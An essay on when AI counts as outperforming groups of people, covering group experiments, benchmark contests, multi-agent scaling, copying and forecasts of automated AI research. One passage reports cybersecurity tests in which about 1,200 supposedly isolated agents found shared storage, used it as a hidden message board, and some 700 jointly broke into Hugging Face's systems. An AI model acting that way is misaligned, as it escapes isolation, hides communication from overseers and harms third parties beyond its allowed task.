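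Economists often describe diminishing returns in research with a simple formula:

Rate of progress ∝ *N*^λ

Suppose a field of *N* researchers advances *N*^λ times as fast as one researcher, where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, a field of 10,000 people advances only 100 times as fast as one researcher, so an AI would need to be 100 times as productive as an individual to keep up with the field. If λ is 0.8, it would need to be about 1,600 times as productive. How hard it is to beat a group therefore depends as much on how its output grows with its size as on the size itself.

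The formula unrealistically sets no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. A year-long experiment takes a year no matter how many researchers there are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasts also need to consider the maximum research effort people can use at once and how quickly technology raises it.

### Experiments with human groups

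AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* surveys experiments that compared groups with individuals, most of them from before 1960.

| Experiment | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon, 1924 | Estimating an object's weight | Averages beat individual estimates, and larger groups did better |
| Shaw, 1932 | Logical, spatial and word puzzles | Groups of four succeeded much more often |
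| Gurnee, 1936 | Learning a maze | Groups were faster and made fewer false moves |
| Thorndike, 1938 | Vocabulary, limericks and crosswords | Groups did better at everything except making crosswords |
| Taylor and Faust, 1952 | Games like Twenty Questions | Groups did better, but groups of four were no better than pairs |
| McHaney and colleagues, 2015 | Detecting deception | Groups that had worked together before beat new groups |

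Most of these results are weaker than they look, because beating a typical individual is much easier than beating the group's best member. If each of four people has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle, there is a 59% chance that at least one of them will solve it. Without real teamwork, the group could therefore succeed about three times as often as an individual, if its members recognize the right answer when someone finds it.

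Shaw found some evidence of teamwork. On two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected a wrong suggestion was usually not the one who had made it.

#### Are some groups generally better than others?

In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues tested groups on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments, negotiation and checkers against a computer. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others. According to AI Impacts, this general ability depended more on how well members coordinated than on their average or highest individual intelligence.

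Critics doubted both findings. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported in 2017 that members' own IQ scores explained almost all the differences between groups in their experiments. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalyzed earlier data and found little support for a single general ability. A 2021 meta-analysis of 22 studies by a team that included Woolley did find such an ability, and how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skills did.

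If Woolley is right, a hundred experts could be a strong or weak human benchmark depending on how they work together, so a definition of the group threshold has to specify how well coordinated they are. Coordination would matter less if her critics are right that building a strong group mostly requires choosing the smartest people.

#### Kasparov against the world

In 1999 Garry Kasparov played an online chess game against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, a team the organizers called the World. The team had a day for each move and chose it by vote. Four strong young players recommended moves, and volunteers discussed them on a public forum, which Kasparov could also read. He won after 62 moves, but said he had never put so much effort into a game.

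Nearly all the voters would have lost quickly on their own, so the group was much stronger than its typical member, but it still lost to one person. This is consistent with the rule that a well-run group does at least as well as its best member, because Kasparov was not on the World team. Another 50,000 average players would probably not have helped, since they would have had few good ideas that the strongest players had missed. The group also had trouble coordinating. Near the end, analysis from the adviser voters had followed most closely didn't reach them in time, and they chose a weak move.

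Real organizations make avoidable mistakes too. One reader of AI Impacts' page argues that corporations are not superintelligences, because people can often identify an error that a company keeps making for years. When the company fires the executive responsible, its share price may rise immediately. An AI might therefore outperform most companies well before it could outperform the same people under ideal management.

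### Where to put the group threshold

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses two reference levels, both fixed as of 2014. The human baseline is the ability of a representative adult with the information and tools available in developed countries. The civilization baseline is the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. If these baselines rose as people got better tools, including AI, an AI could improve for years without getting any closer to them. The civilization baseline is useful for picturing how far AI might go, but it can't be used to measure whether AI has reached that level, because nobody can test all of humanity and there is no unit for its combined ability.

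Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* defines levels of capability by time and group size. It extends his idea of a *t*-AGI, an AI compared with experts who have a time limit *t*, to a (*t*, *n*)-AGI, which beats any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. Ngo says he typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could do more in a year than everyone on Earth working together.

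Small values of *t* and *n* are easy to test. A programming contest with teams of three and a five-hour limit tests for (5 hours, 3) at one task. The full version is untestable, because it would require all of humanity to spend a year on a benchmark. Requiring all *n* people to take part is also a problem, since 8 billion people might do worse than the best thousand of them.

Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the human side use whatever group size works best. They count a system as ASI if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in a research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem. The experts get only the technology and knowledge of 2010. Otherwise, they could always match an ASI by building one and asking it for the answer. The AI should also need less time, perhaps one year instead of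 ten.

With 30,000 experts, this comes to 300,000 years of human work, compared with 8 billion years under Ngo's standard. Neither standard is strictly harder, though. A clinical trial might take five years no matter how many people worked on it, so DeepMind's 30,000 experts could finish it in their ten years, but Ngo's 8 billion people could not finish it in one.

Nobody can run this comparison directly either, but a historical test could be a partial substitute. Researchers could train an AI only on material from before 2010 and ask it to make the discoveries that people in some field made over the next ten years. The AI might instead make different discoveries of equal value, and judges would have to compare the two sets. The human researchers also got better instruments during those ten years, an advantage that the definition rules out. In fields that depend on experiments, the AI would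 also need a laboratory.

#### When adding people no longer helps

Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition they call "human obsolescence", under which an AI is an ASI if it does virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. They reject it because it could set the bar much higher, since people might keep improving an AI's work long after the AI had surpassed them. It could also give the false impression that people would have no role, when someone still has to decide which results are useful and worthwhile.

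This definition is the easiest of the four to test, because testers can reuse the synergy test from centaur chess, with a group in place of one player. The AI passes if adding the group doesn't improve its results. If the group alone could do better than the AI, the combined team could ignore the AI and do better too. An AI that passes should therefore be at least as good as the group, as long as the team knows when to overrule it. A badly run group might fail to improve the results even when there was room for improvement.

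| Threshold | People | Time | Tools | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilization baseline | All of humanity | Not specified | Those of 2014 | No |
| (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI | All of humanity | One year | Not specified | Only for small groups and short times |
| DeepMind's threshold | Tens of thousands of experts | Ten years | Those of 2010 | Only indirectly, from past research |
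| Human obsolescence | A large group working with the AI | Not specified | Include the AI itself | Yes, on projects short enough to repeat |

### Contests between AI and human teams

AI has beaten groups of people at single tasks. In May 2017, the week it beat Ke Jie, AlphaGo also won a game against five Chinese professionals, who played as a team and could discuss every move. All five had won world titles, so the team was a strong human benchmark, but one game is little evidence. The players also shared a clock of two and a half hours, so discussing moves took time that a single player could have used to think.

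The 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest are better evidence. Each of the 139 university teams had three students, one computer, and five hours to solve 12 problems. The best team solved 11. Under the same time limit, OpenAI's system solved all 12 and Google DeepMind's solved 10, including the one that no human team solved. The human teams would have had only 11 solutions even if they had pooled their answers, so OpenAI's system outperformed all of them combined on this set of problems. But the human contestants were students who had to take turns at a keyboard, and OpenAI did not say how much computing its system used.

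#### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which about 40 strong undergraduates and experts worked in eight teams. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 of the problems and could use the internet but not generative AI.

| Contestant | Share of the 23 problems solved |
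|---|---|
| Average team | 19% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 22% |
| Best team | About 26% |
| All eight teams pooled | About 35% |

The AI did slightly better than the average team and slightly worse than the best. It solved only problems that at least one human team had also solved.

The average is too low to represent a well-chosen group, because no team had an expert in all four of the advanced fields on the test. The pooled score is too high, because it gives people eight attempts at each problem and the AI only one. Epoch AI therefore estimated that a fair human score for these problems was about 20% to 30%. It also adjusted the scores to the difficulty of the full benchmark, which gave 30% for the average team and 52% for the pool. But the same adjustment gave o4-mini 37%, when it had scored 19% on the full benchmark, so Epoch AI doubted the method.

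Pooling several attempts by an AI would make the comparison fairer. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that 16 attempts by ChatGPT Agent together solved 49% of the benchmark, and 32 attempts by GPT-5 solved 46%. GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other model in the analysis had solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it was the only model that could search the web. A different tool therefore added more new answers than extra attempts by a similar model did.

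Tier 4, the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, has problems that can take experts weeks. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, or 17% with two attempts pooled. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI used for scoring, but early access doesn't explain the score, because GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the 20 problems OpenAI had not seen and 25% of the other 28.

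In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the problems in a corrected version of the tier, then the last remaining problem that no AI had solved. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning it was too easy to measure further progress.

GPT-6 Astra is almost certainly better at the Tier 4 problems than any individual mathematician, since the problems cover more fields than one person could master. No human team has taken the test, so it is unknown whether the model is better than a group. The problems have known answers, so a team of the people who wrote them could also score close to 100%, and the test would not show which was stronger.

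Unsolved problems don't have this limit. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom test AI on 68 conjectures by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. The AI must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%.

This score is more impressive than 3% sounds, because no mathematician had solved any of the 68 problems. But it doesn't show that AI has surpassed mathematicians. Bloom chose the 68 from 652 open problems, so the test includes only problems that people have so far failed to solve. A test made up only of problems that AI had failed to solve would favor people just as unfairly. Some of the conjectures may also have received little attention. A fairer test would give mathematicians and AI the same few years to work on a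 fixed list of problems that neither had solved, then compare how many each solved.

### When many AIs count as one

OpenAI got its perfect score in the programming finals with two models. GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, and an experimental model solved the other. It seems fair to count the two as one side, because the human teams had three members each. But if any number of AIs can count as one side, a company could claim that its AI had beaten a group of people when it had used a larger group of AIs.

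Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances. They set their threshold at outperforming large groups of experts, partly to avoid distinguishing individuals from collectives. This works for their purposes, but anyone designing a test still needs a rule for what counts as one system.

It is reasonable to treat a group of AI instances like a company and count them as one system if someone can give them a single task and get back a single result. Testers should then add up all the computing, money and human help the instances used. Under this rule, a thousand agents that build one program together are one system, but a million copies of a chatbot that answer customers separately are not. If a person divides up the work and chooses the best result, the system is a mixed team and its score should not count as the AI's alone.

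The number of systems being tested can change during a test if separate AI agents start working as a group. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes cybersecurity tests in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that the testers thought were isolated found a shared storage area and turned it into a message board. About 700 of them then worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

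### What more agents add

One way AI could become group-superhuman is for a developer to run many copies of a good model. This would work only if the copies could do much more together than one could alone.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using models from three companies. They gave every configuration the same tools, instructions and computing budget. The largest improvement over a single agent was 80.8%, on financial analysis, where a lead agent could give each part of the problem to a different agent. The largest drop was 70%, on a planning game in which each step depended on the ones before it. On web browsing, teams whose agents communicated directly with each other did 9.2% better than a single agent.

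A single agent remembers everything it has read and done, while a team has to compress this into messages, which lose details. Communication also uses part of the team's budget, leaving less for the task. Errors spread 17.2 times as much as with a single agent when agents worked separately and only combined their results at the end, and 4.4 times as much when a lead agent checked the work.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a task set. This is a rough rule, since their full statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in results. A simple example shows why we might expect such a threshold. If agents discuss their answers in rounds, each wrong agent might have a 30% chance per round of switching to the right answer, and each right agent a 10% chance of switching to a wrong one. If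 half the agents start out right, the share rises by 10 percentage points in the first round. If 80% start out right, it falls by two points, because few agents are left to correct. The share stays the same at 75%, or 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1). *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives the general formula, the chance of a correction divided by the sum of the two chances.

#### Discussion or just more attempts?

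A team of five agents also uses at least five times as much computing as one agent giving one answer, so it should do better even if the discussion is worthless. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined nine studies to separate the effect of discussion from that of extra computing. In one of them, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average. A simple vote among five agents' first answers was right 74.7% of the time, but after the agents debated, they were right 71.5% of the time. Debate therefore lowered the team's accuracy by 3.2 points, though the team still beat a single answer by 4.5 points.

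In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team beat a single quick answer, the team did no better than several independent answers from one model. Across the nine studies, teams did about four percentage points worse on average than such baselines, some of which had matched budgets.

In theory, agents that all have the same evidence shouldn't gain much from discussion, because their messages can't contain any information about the answer that the evidence doesn't. Discussion may still help an agent reason about the evidence, but so can more thinking by a single agent.

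Groups have more to gain when their members know different things. Suppose three agents each see the result of one coin toss and have to determine whether the number of heads is odd. All three results together give the answer, but one or two don't help at all. However, when Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested AI agents on four-choice problems with the evidence split between them, their debates did worse than random guessing, even though the group as a whole had the right information.

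#### Quality, cost and speed

More recent tests have had somewhat better results, but at a higher cost. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compared a single coding agent with a main agent that could give work to others. Over 30 tasks, the teams scored 2.2 points higher on average but cost 2.6 times as much. At equal cost, the single agent scored higher in most comparisons. Teams were faster at first, though. On one set of tasks, they reached 80% of the single agent's final score in 10 minutes, while the single agent took 15.

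*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found similar results for competitive programming. Having a model repeatedly check and improve one solution used text more efficiently than having it produce many solutions in parallel, but took longer. The best results came from combining the two, with the model separately refining each of up to 16 parallel attempts.

Larger teams of AI agents are not always better either. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that debate accuracy rose as agents were added, up to four, and then fell. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which applies Brooks's idea to AI, cites several studies in which the gains from more agents leveled off or reversed.

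Extra agents reliably save time on work that divides easily, but they don't reliably produce better work than one agent with the same budget. The main weakness of this evidence is that a single agent can do most of the test tasks reasonably well by itself. Human organizations are most useful for jobs that are too big for any one member, like designing an airliner. AI teams might show larger gains on such jobs, but testing this would be very expensive.

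AI developers also seem to find coordination difficult. Imas and colleagues report that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs at the frontier to agents working together rather than to single agents working for longer. Agents trained as a team often learn to work independently instead.

### AI against every possible firm

*Organizing Intelligence* presents an economic model in which AI competes with whole firms. Imas and colleagues compare the AI with every mix of human abilities that a firm could assemble, rather than with one person.

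In the paper's main example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. Making a product requires both skills, so a firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average coding and writing scores, which is low if either score is low. A coder or writer alone has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of both averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5. The paper calls this gain from combining different people "mosaic intelligence".

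An AI that scored 4 at both skills would have a competence of 4, more than twice that of any individual, but would still lose to the mixed firm. Copying the AI wouldn't change this, because every copy has the same strengths and weaknesses. An AI that scored 6 at both would beat every possible human firm on competence, although any coder would still be better at coding.

The second result depends on averaging the members' scores, which assumes that the writers' poor coding holds the firm back. If the coders did all the coding and the writers all the writing, the firm would effectively score 9 at both and beat the AI easily. An AI can therefore outperform badly organized people long before it can outperform the same people when they divide the work well. The paper's definition of superintelligence is stricter, requiring the AI to beat every human at both skills.

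#### The best size for a team

The model treats coordination as a separate ability, which determines how large a firm can grow before each member starts to produce less. If *c* is the members' average coordination score, the best size is:

*m* = 1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1

| Average coordination score | Best size |
|---|---|
| 0.75 (coders and writers) | 6 |
| 0.78 (the same six people with a good coordinator) | 7 |
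| 0.90 | 16 or 17 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or higher | No limit |

Twelve specialists produce 165.3 units in total when split into two firms of six, but 158.9 in a single firm. The coordinators are the worst in the model at both coding and writing, but adding one raises everyone's output, so a test of individual skills would miss most of their value.

Greater competence raises each member's output but doesn't change the best group size. A far more skilled AI with the same coordination score would still work best in groups of about seven. If its score passed 1, each copy would produce more as the group grew, without limit. Imas and colleagues call such an AI "supercooperative". They think it is possible because copies of a model can share a goal and pass on everything they have read and done, while people forget details and pursue their own careers.

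The scores and the constant 1.75 are invented, and the paper presents the results as consequences of its assumptions, not as forecasts. Nobody has measured coordination on this scale for people or for AI. The experiments with teams of agents suggest that current AI would score well below 1, because the agents lose details when they pass work on and so don't share everything they know.

In the model, AI could outperform a large human organization in two ways. A few copies could be so competent that they do more than thousands of people, or a huge number of copies with ordinary skills could coordinate better than people can. Tests of a single copy would give warning of the first but could miss the second completely, because each copy would perform no better than a typical professional.

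## How one stage could lead to the next, and how fast

All-task parity might lead to group-superhuman AI without anyone building a smarter model, because AI can be copied quickly. A hospital needs ten years or more to train another excellent surgeon, but a company with an AI that matched a skilled professional could start a second copy within minutes, and a thousand more if it had enough computers. AI could also move up the stages by doing AI research, with each generation helping to build a better one. The two routes support each other, since many of the copies could work as AI researchers.

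### Running many copies

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems over brains, all of which grow as computers improve:

- They can take in and produce information much faster. Today's language models can read several books in seconds.
- More computing power lets them think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once.
- Their working memory can be far larger than a person's, and they already memorize large parts of the internet.
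- They can move to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps even while running.
- Their owners can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned, and can pause and restart the copies at will.
- They can share experience directly, so thousands of copies can learn from what one of them did.

A firm could train one copy of an AI system to handle a new tax law, start ten thousand more copies of it in the week before the filing deadline, and pause them afterwards. Human accountants would each have to learn the law separately.

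A rough calculation shows how much copying could add. Suppose a company has an AI at all-task parity, which no company had in November 2026, and its copies compete with 30,000 human experts. The calculation needs four assumptions:

1. The company runs 30,000 copies at once. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about this many agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026.
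2. Each copy works five times as fast as a person.
3. Copies work all 168 hours of the week and people work 40, which multiplies a copy's output by another 4.2.
4. The output of *N* workers again grows as *N*^λ, with a lower λ for worse coordination.

One copy then produces 5 × 4.2 = 21 times as much as one expert, and all the copies together produce 21 × 30,000^λ times as much. The table lists output in multiples of one expert's.

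| λ for the copies | λ for the experts | Output of 30,000 copies | Output of 30,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 80,000 | 3,800 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3,600 | 170 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 3,600 | 3,800 |

If the copies coordinate as well as the experts, they produce 21 times as much, whatever the value of λ. If they coordinate much worse, they produce slightly less than the experts despite working faster. The experiments with teams of AI agents make the second case plausible for current systems.

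More computing could make up for poor coordination. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold per year. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of it. Multiplied together, these come to 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down. If the company used a year's growth only to run more copies, it would have 300,000, and even with a λ of 0.5 they would produce three times as much as the experts. Finishing in a tenth of the experts' time, as Genewein and colleagues expect of an ASI, would take about 3.3 million copies, or two years of growth.

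Spending on hardware can't grow this fast forever. Even without that growth, Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of running a given AI workload to fall by at least a factor of four per year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. But a more capable model may need much more computing per copy, and companies may prefer to use their computers to train new models.

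The calculation also assumes that, for any kind of work, the output of many workers can be added together. A field of 30,000 experts includes its best people, while 30,000 copies of an AI that matches a typical expert would all work at that typical level. The copies could check a huge number of possible drug compounds, but a thousand ordinary novelists working together don't write a better novel than one great novelist. They could write a thousand novels and publish the best one, but only if they could identify it.

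Genewein and colleagues think it would be hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, amounted to ASI. They see the main question as whether computing can keep growing for long enough. They are probably right about work that people can divide up or do better with more time, which covers most of engineering and much of science. Their claim is weaker for tasks that depend on a rare idea, which matters because the group-superhuman stage requires AI to outperform groups of people at virtually every task.

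### AI that does AI research

I. J. Good, who gave the first well-known definition of superintelligence, argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a machine better than itself. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that the argument depends on repetition, with the first AI building a second, the second building a third, and so on.

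Good's argument starts with a machine far more capable than people, but the process could start much earlier. According to Genewein and colleagues, even AI that was no better than people at research could speed it up by being faster and more numerous. AI research is also only one field, so a system could become superhuman at it while still being bad at architecture or bookkeeping, and then help build systems that fix those weaknesses. Parity on all tasks would then result from automated AI research rather than precede it.

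Genewein and colleagues describe three ways in which AI can improve AI. First, it can write better code and design better chips. Second, it can produce data that makes the next system better, which is how DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go. AlphaZero's neural network suggested moves, a search through possible continuations found better ones, and the network then trained on the results. AlphaZero went from random to superhuman play with no change to its design. Third, groups of AIs can specialize and use the time they save to grow and specialize further. Human specialization worked this way too, since Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had spent his days farming.

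#### What happens if the people leave

Ajeya Cotra proposes a way to say how far AI has taken over a field. In Planned Obsolescence, she asks how much the field's output would fall if all the people left, and how much it would fall if all the AIs did. This gives three thresholds:

- A field reaches *adequacy* when AI could keep making some progress, however slowly, with no people at all.
- It reaches *parity* when losing the AIs would slow progress more than losing the people would.
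- It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output.

The field of AI research could pass Cotra's parity threshold while AIs were still worse than people at many important parts of the work, as long as AI labor as a whole mattered more than human labor. Parity in the five stages instead compares scores at a task.

In the table, the field produces 100 when people and machines work together. The farming row follows Cotra's example, and the other numbers are invented.

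| | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Farming today, with machines in place of AI | 0 | Well under 10 |
| AI research just past adequacy | 2 | 50 |
| AI research just past parity | 40 | 35 |
| AI research at supremacy | 105 | 5 |

Farming depends heavily on machines but still hasn't reached adequacy, because tractors do nothing without people. The share of output lost by removing the machines and the share lost by removing the people can add up to far more than 100%, because each makes the other more productive.

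Cotra has also used the term "full automation of AI R&D" (research and development) for the point at which the leading AI company could fire its whole technical staff and slow its progress by less than 25%. She calls the 25% arbitrary and puts this milestone somewhat beyond parity. Supremacy is further still, and resembles chess today, where a human partner costs money without adding anything.

Cotra thinks AI research is very close to adequacy. She suspects that AI agents left alone today would get stuck and that progress would stop within weeks, but she wouldn't be shocked to learn that they had already reached adequacy. She expects adequacy within the next couple of years and parity about two years after that. At that point, millions of AI systems would be doing the research that thousands of people do now, so she expects supremacy within one more year.

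Cotra applies the same thresholds to AI production, which covers everything needed to make and run AI, including mines, chip factories and power plants. AI that had reached supremacy in research could probably learn physical skills from far less data than current systems need. She thinks production would then mainly require building enough robots and putting AI in enough places. Adequacy in production is close to her milestone of a self-sufficient AI population. Supremacy in production would require such a wide range of skills that, in her view, human involvement would make the results worse for any physical goal whose success an alien could judge, such as mining ore or launching something into space.

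Building the robots may be the hardest part. Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate this in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, and Lee believes that self-sufficient AI might never happen. Part of their disagreement is about tacit knowledge, the skills that workers have but never write down. An AI can read every manual for a chip factory and still lack what the factory's technicians know from experience.

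Nobody is likely to run Cotra's experiment, at least for adequacy. As she points out, no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it, so AIs could cross the threshold without anyone noticing.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project forecasts five milestones from automated programming to ASI. The first three are narrower than the last two, top-human-expert-dominating AI and ASI, which cover virtually all cognitive tasks.

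| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace the entire coding staff of an AI project |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the best human researcher's research taste, and so automate all of AI research |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the project's best researcher by twice that person's lead over the median researcher |

*Research taste* is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In this sequence, AI systems become expert at AI research before they become expert across many fields, so a system could be the best AI researcher in the world and still be a mediocre lawyer.

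The AI Futures Project also describes its automated coder milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. This is Cotra's parity applied to programming. A reader of the project's blog objected that no company faces this choice, so two people who disagreed about whether the milestone had passed could not settle it. One of the forecasters accepted the criticism but said the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse. Another reader suggested watching for when spending on AI approaches spending on engineers' salaries, which could be checked in a company's accounts.

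#### When an automated coder might arrive

The forecast extends the trend in METR's time horizons to the point where an AI could replace a coding staff. In April 2026, the model with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings gave a date of June 2028 for an automated coder, and with his colleague Eli Lifland's settings it gave November 2029.

Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree mainly about the time horizon that an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo thinks it is enough to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person one year, while Lifland's estimate is 125 years. Lifland wants higher reliability, and the two also count time differently when many people work on a task in parallel. Kokotajlo puts the current doubling time at 4 months, and Lifland puts it at 4.5. With Lifland's doubling time, Kokotajlo's forecast moves to October 2028, and with Lifland's required horizon as well, it moves to December 2029.

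A requirement 125 times as long therefore delays the forecast by only 14 months. Multiplying a horizon by 125 requires about seven doublings, which would take 31 months at 4.5 months each. The delay is less than half that because the model assumes that doublings get faster, partly because AI helps with the research. If they don't, the date could be much later. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that assuming steady exponential growth made his forecast five years later, 2034, or 2030 if horizons kept doubling about every four months.

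The forecasts have also changed a lot. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one had. About two of those years came from diminishing returns to research and from lower estimates of how much early AI systems would help. The project says progress over the next few months was faster than it expected, so it moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo reduced the horizon he required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Such changes are reasonable responses to new evidence, but they suggest that all of these dates are uncertain by at least several years.

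#### From automated coder to ASI

In the model, the time from an automated coder to ASI depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves as the inputs to AI progress grow. Kokotajlo sets this parameter to 3.0 and Lifland sets it to 2.1. With Kokotajlo's settings, the transition takes one year. Changing only this parameter to Lifland's value makes it 1.75 years.

These intervals come from the forecasters' middle estimates, and the range around them is wide. In December 2025, the model with Lifland's settings gave a 26% chance that ASI would follow an automated coder within a year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, mostly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, manufacturing and the rest of the economy.

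There is little evidence for the value of the key parameter. The project estimated it from how quickly AI has passed through the range of human ability on various measures. But AI took about half a century to cross that range in chess and about three years in image labeling, and nobody knows whether research taste will be more like chess or image labeling. Kokotajlo trusts the model less for this interval than for the arrival of an automated coder, though he considers it the best model available.

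### What could slow the process down

#### The parts that AI can't do

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a process has a limited effect on the whole. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI can do 95% of the work 100 times as fast. The AI's part then takes about one day, but the people's part still takes five, so the project takes about six days and goes about 17 times as fast. Even if the AI's part took no time, the project would still take five days, so it could go at most 20 times as fast.

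| Share of the work that AI does 100 times as fast | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 4.8 |
| 95% | 17 |
| 99% | 50 |
| 100% | 100 |

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude writes code faster than people can check it.

Amdahl's law, often used to argue that progress will be slow, also implies that automating the last few percent of the work matters most. Raising the automated share from 50% to 80% adds less than three to the speed-up, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds 33. Research could therefore seem to speed up only modestly for years and then accelerate sharply as AI took over the last human jobs. One of those jobs is checking AI's work, so a company could also remove the bottleneck by checking less carefully.

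The same arithmetic helps in judging predictions. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures that Anthropic considers possible. In one, progress stalls, perhaps for lack of energy and chips. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because it sees no sign of slowing yet. In another, AI improves itself without people. In the third, people still choose the direction, and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. To do the work of 10,000, each person would have to produce 100 times as much as now, so people could do at most 1% of the work that the same output takes today. For 100,000, they could do at most 0.1%. That would leave them very little time to direct anything in detail.

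#### Experiments and computing power

Researchers test ideas about AI by training and running models, which requires computers. A company that added a million AI systems as researchers but no chips would have a million people's worth of ideas to test on the same machines. The AI systems would also need some of those chips to run.

How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Suppose the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of research labor times computing power. Multiplying labor by 1,000 while computing power stays the same would make progress about 32 times as fast. If thinking can't replace experiments at all, extra researchers add nothing once all the computers are in use. If it can replace them easily, progress could become much more than 32 times as fast.

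AI researchers with better judgment about which experiments to run would waste fewer of them. Lifland also expects companies with vast amounts of AI labor to move toward research that needs more thought and less computing. But Genewein and colleagues note that researchers tend to need larger experiments as a field advances, and that even the fastest digital researcher has to wait for the results. New chips also take time to manufacture, and AI can't speed up every physical step. A fast transition is still possible, but these limits make it very unlikely that progress will speed up in proportion to the number of AI researchers.

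#### Ideas that get harder to find

Early researchers in a field tend to find the easiest improvements, so later ones need more effort for the same progress. Whether AI research accelerates depends on whether the AI systems doing it improve fast enough to outweigh this effect.

Suppose one round of progress doubles the research ability of the AI workforce. If the next doubling takes 1.4 times as much research, the workforce will finish it in 1.4 / 2 = 0.7 times as long as the last one. If it takes 2.4 times as much research, the next doubling will take 1.2 times as long. If each doubling takes *b* times as long as the one before and the first takes time *T*, then *n* doublings take:

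*T* × (1 − *b*^*n*) / (1 − *b*), or simply *nT* if *b* is 1

The table shows how long ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, would take if the first took six months.

| Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.7 times as long | 19 months |
| The same time | 5 years |
| 1.2 times as long | 13 years |

The 0.7 and 1.2 come from two AI Futures Project models. In the older model, each doubling of research speed takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the newer model's median case, each takes 1.2 times as long if better research taste alone drives progress. Doublings got faster in 38% of the newer model's simulations. Growing supplies of computing make progress faster than the table shows, but a modest difference in how quickly ideas get harder to find can still determine whether the result is an explosion or ordinary technological progress.

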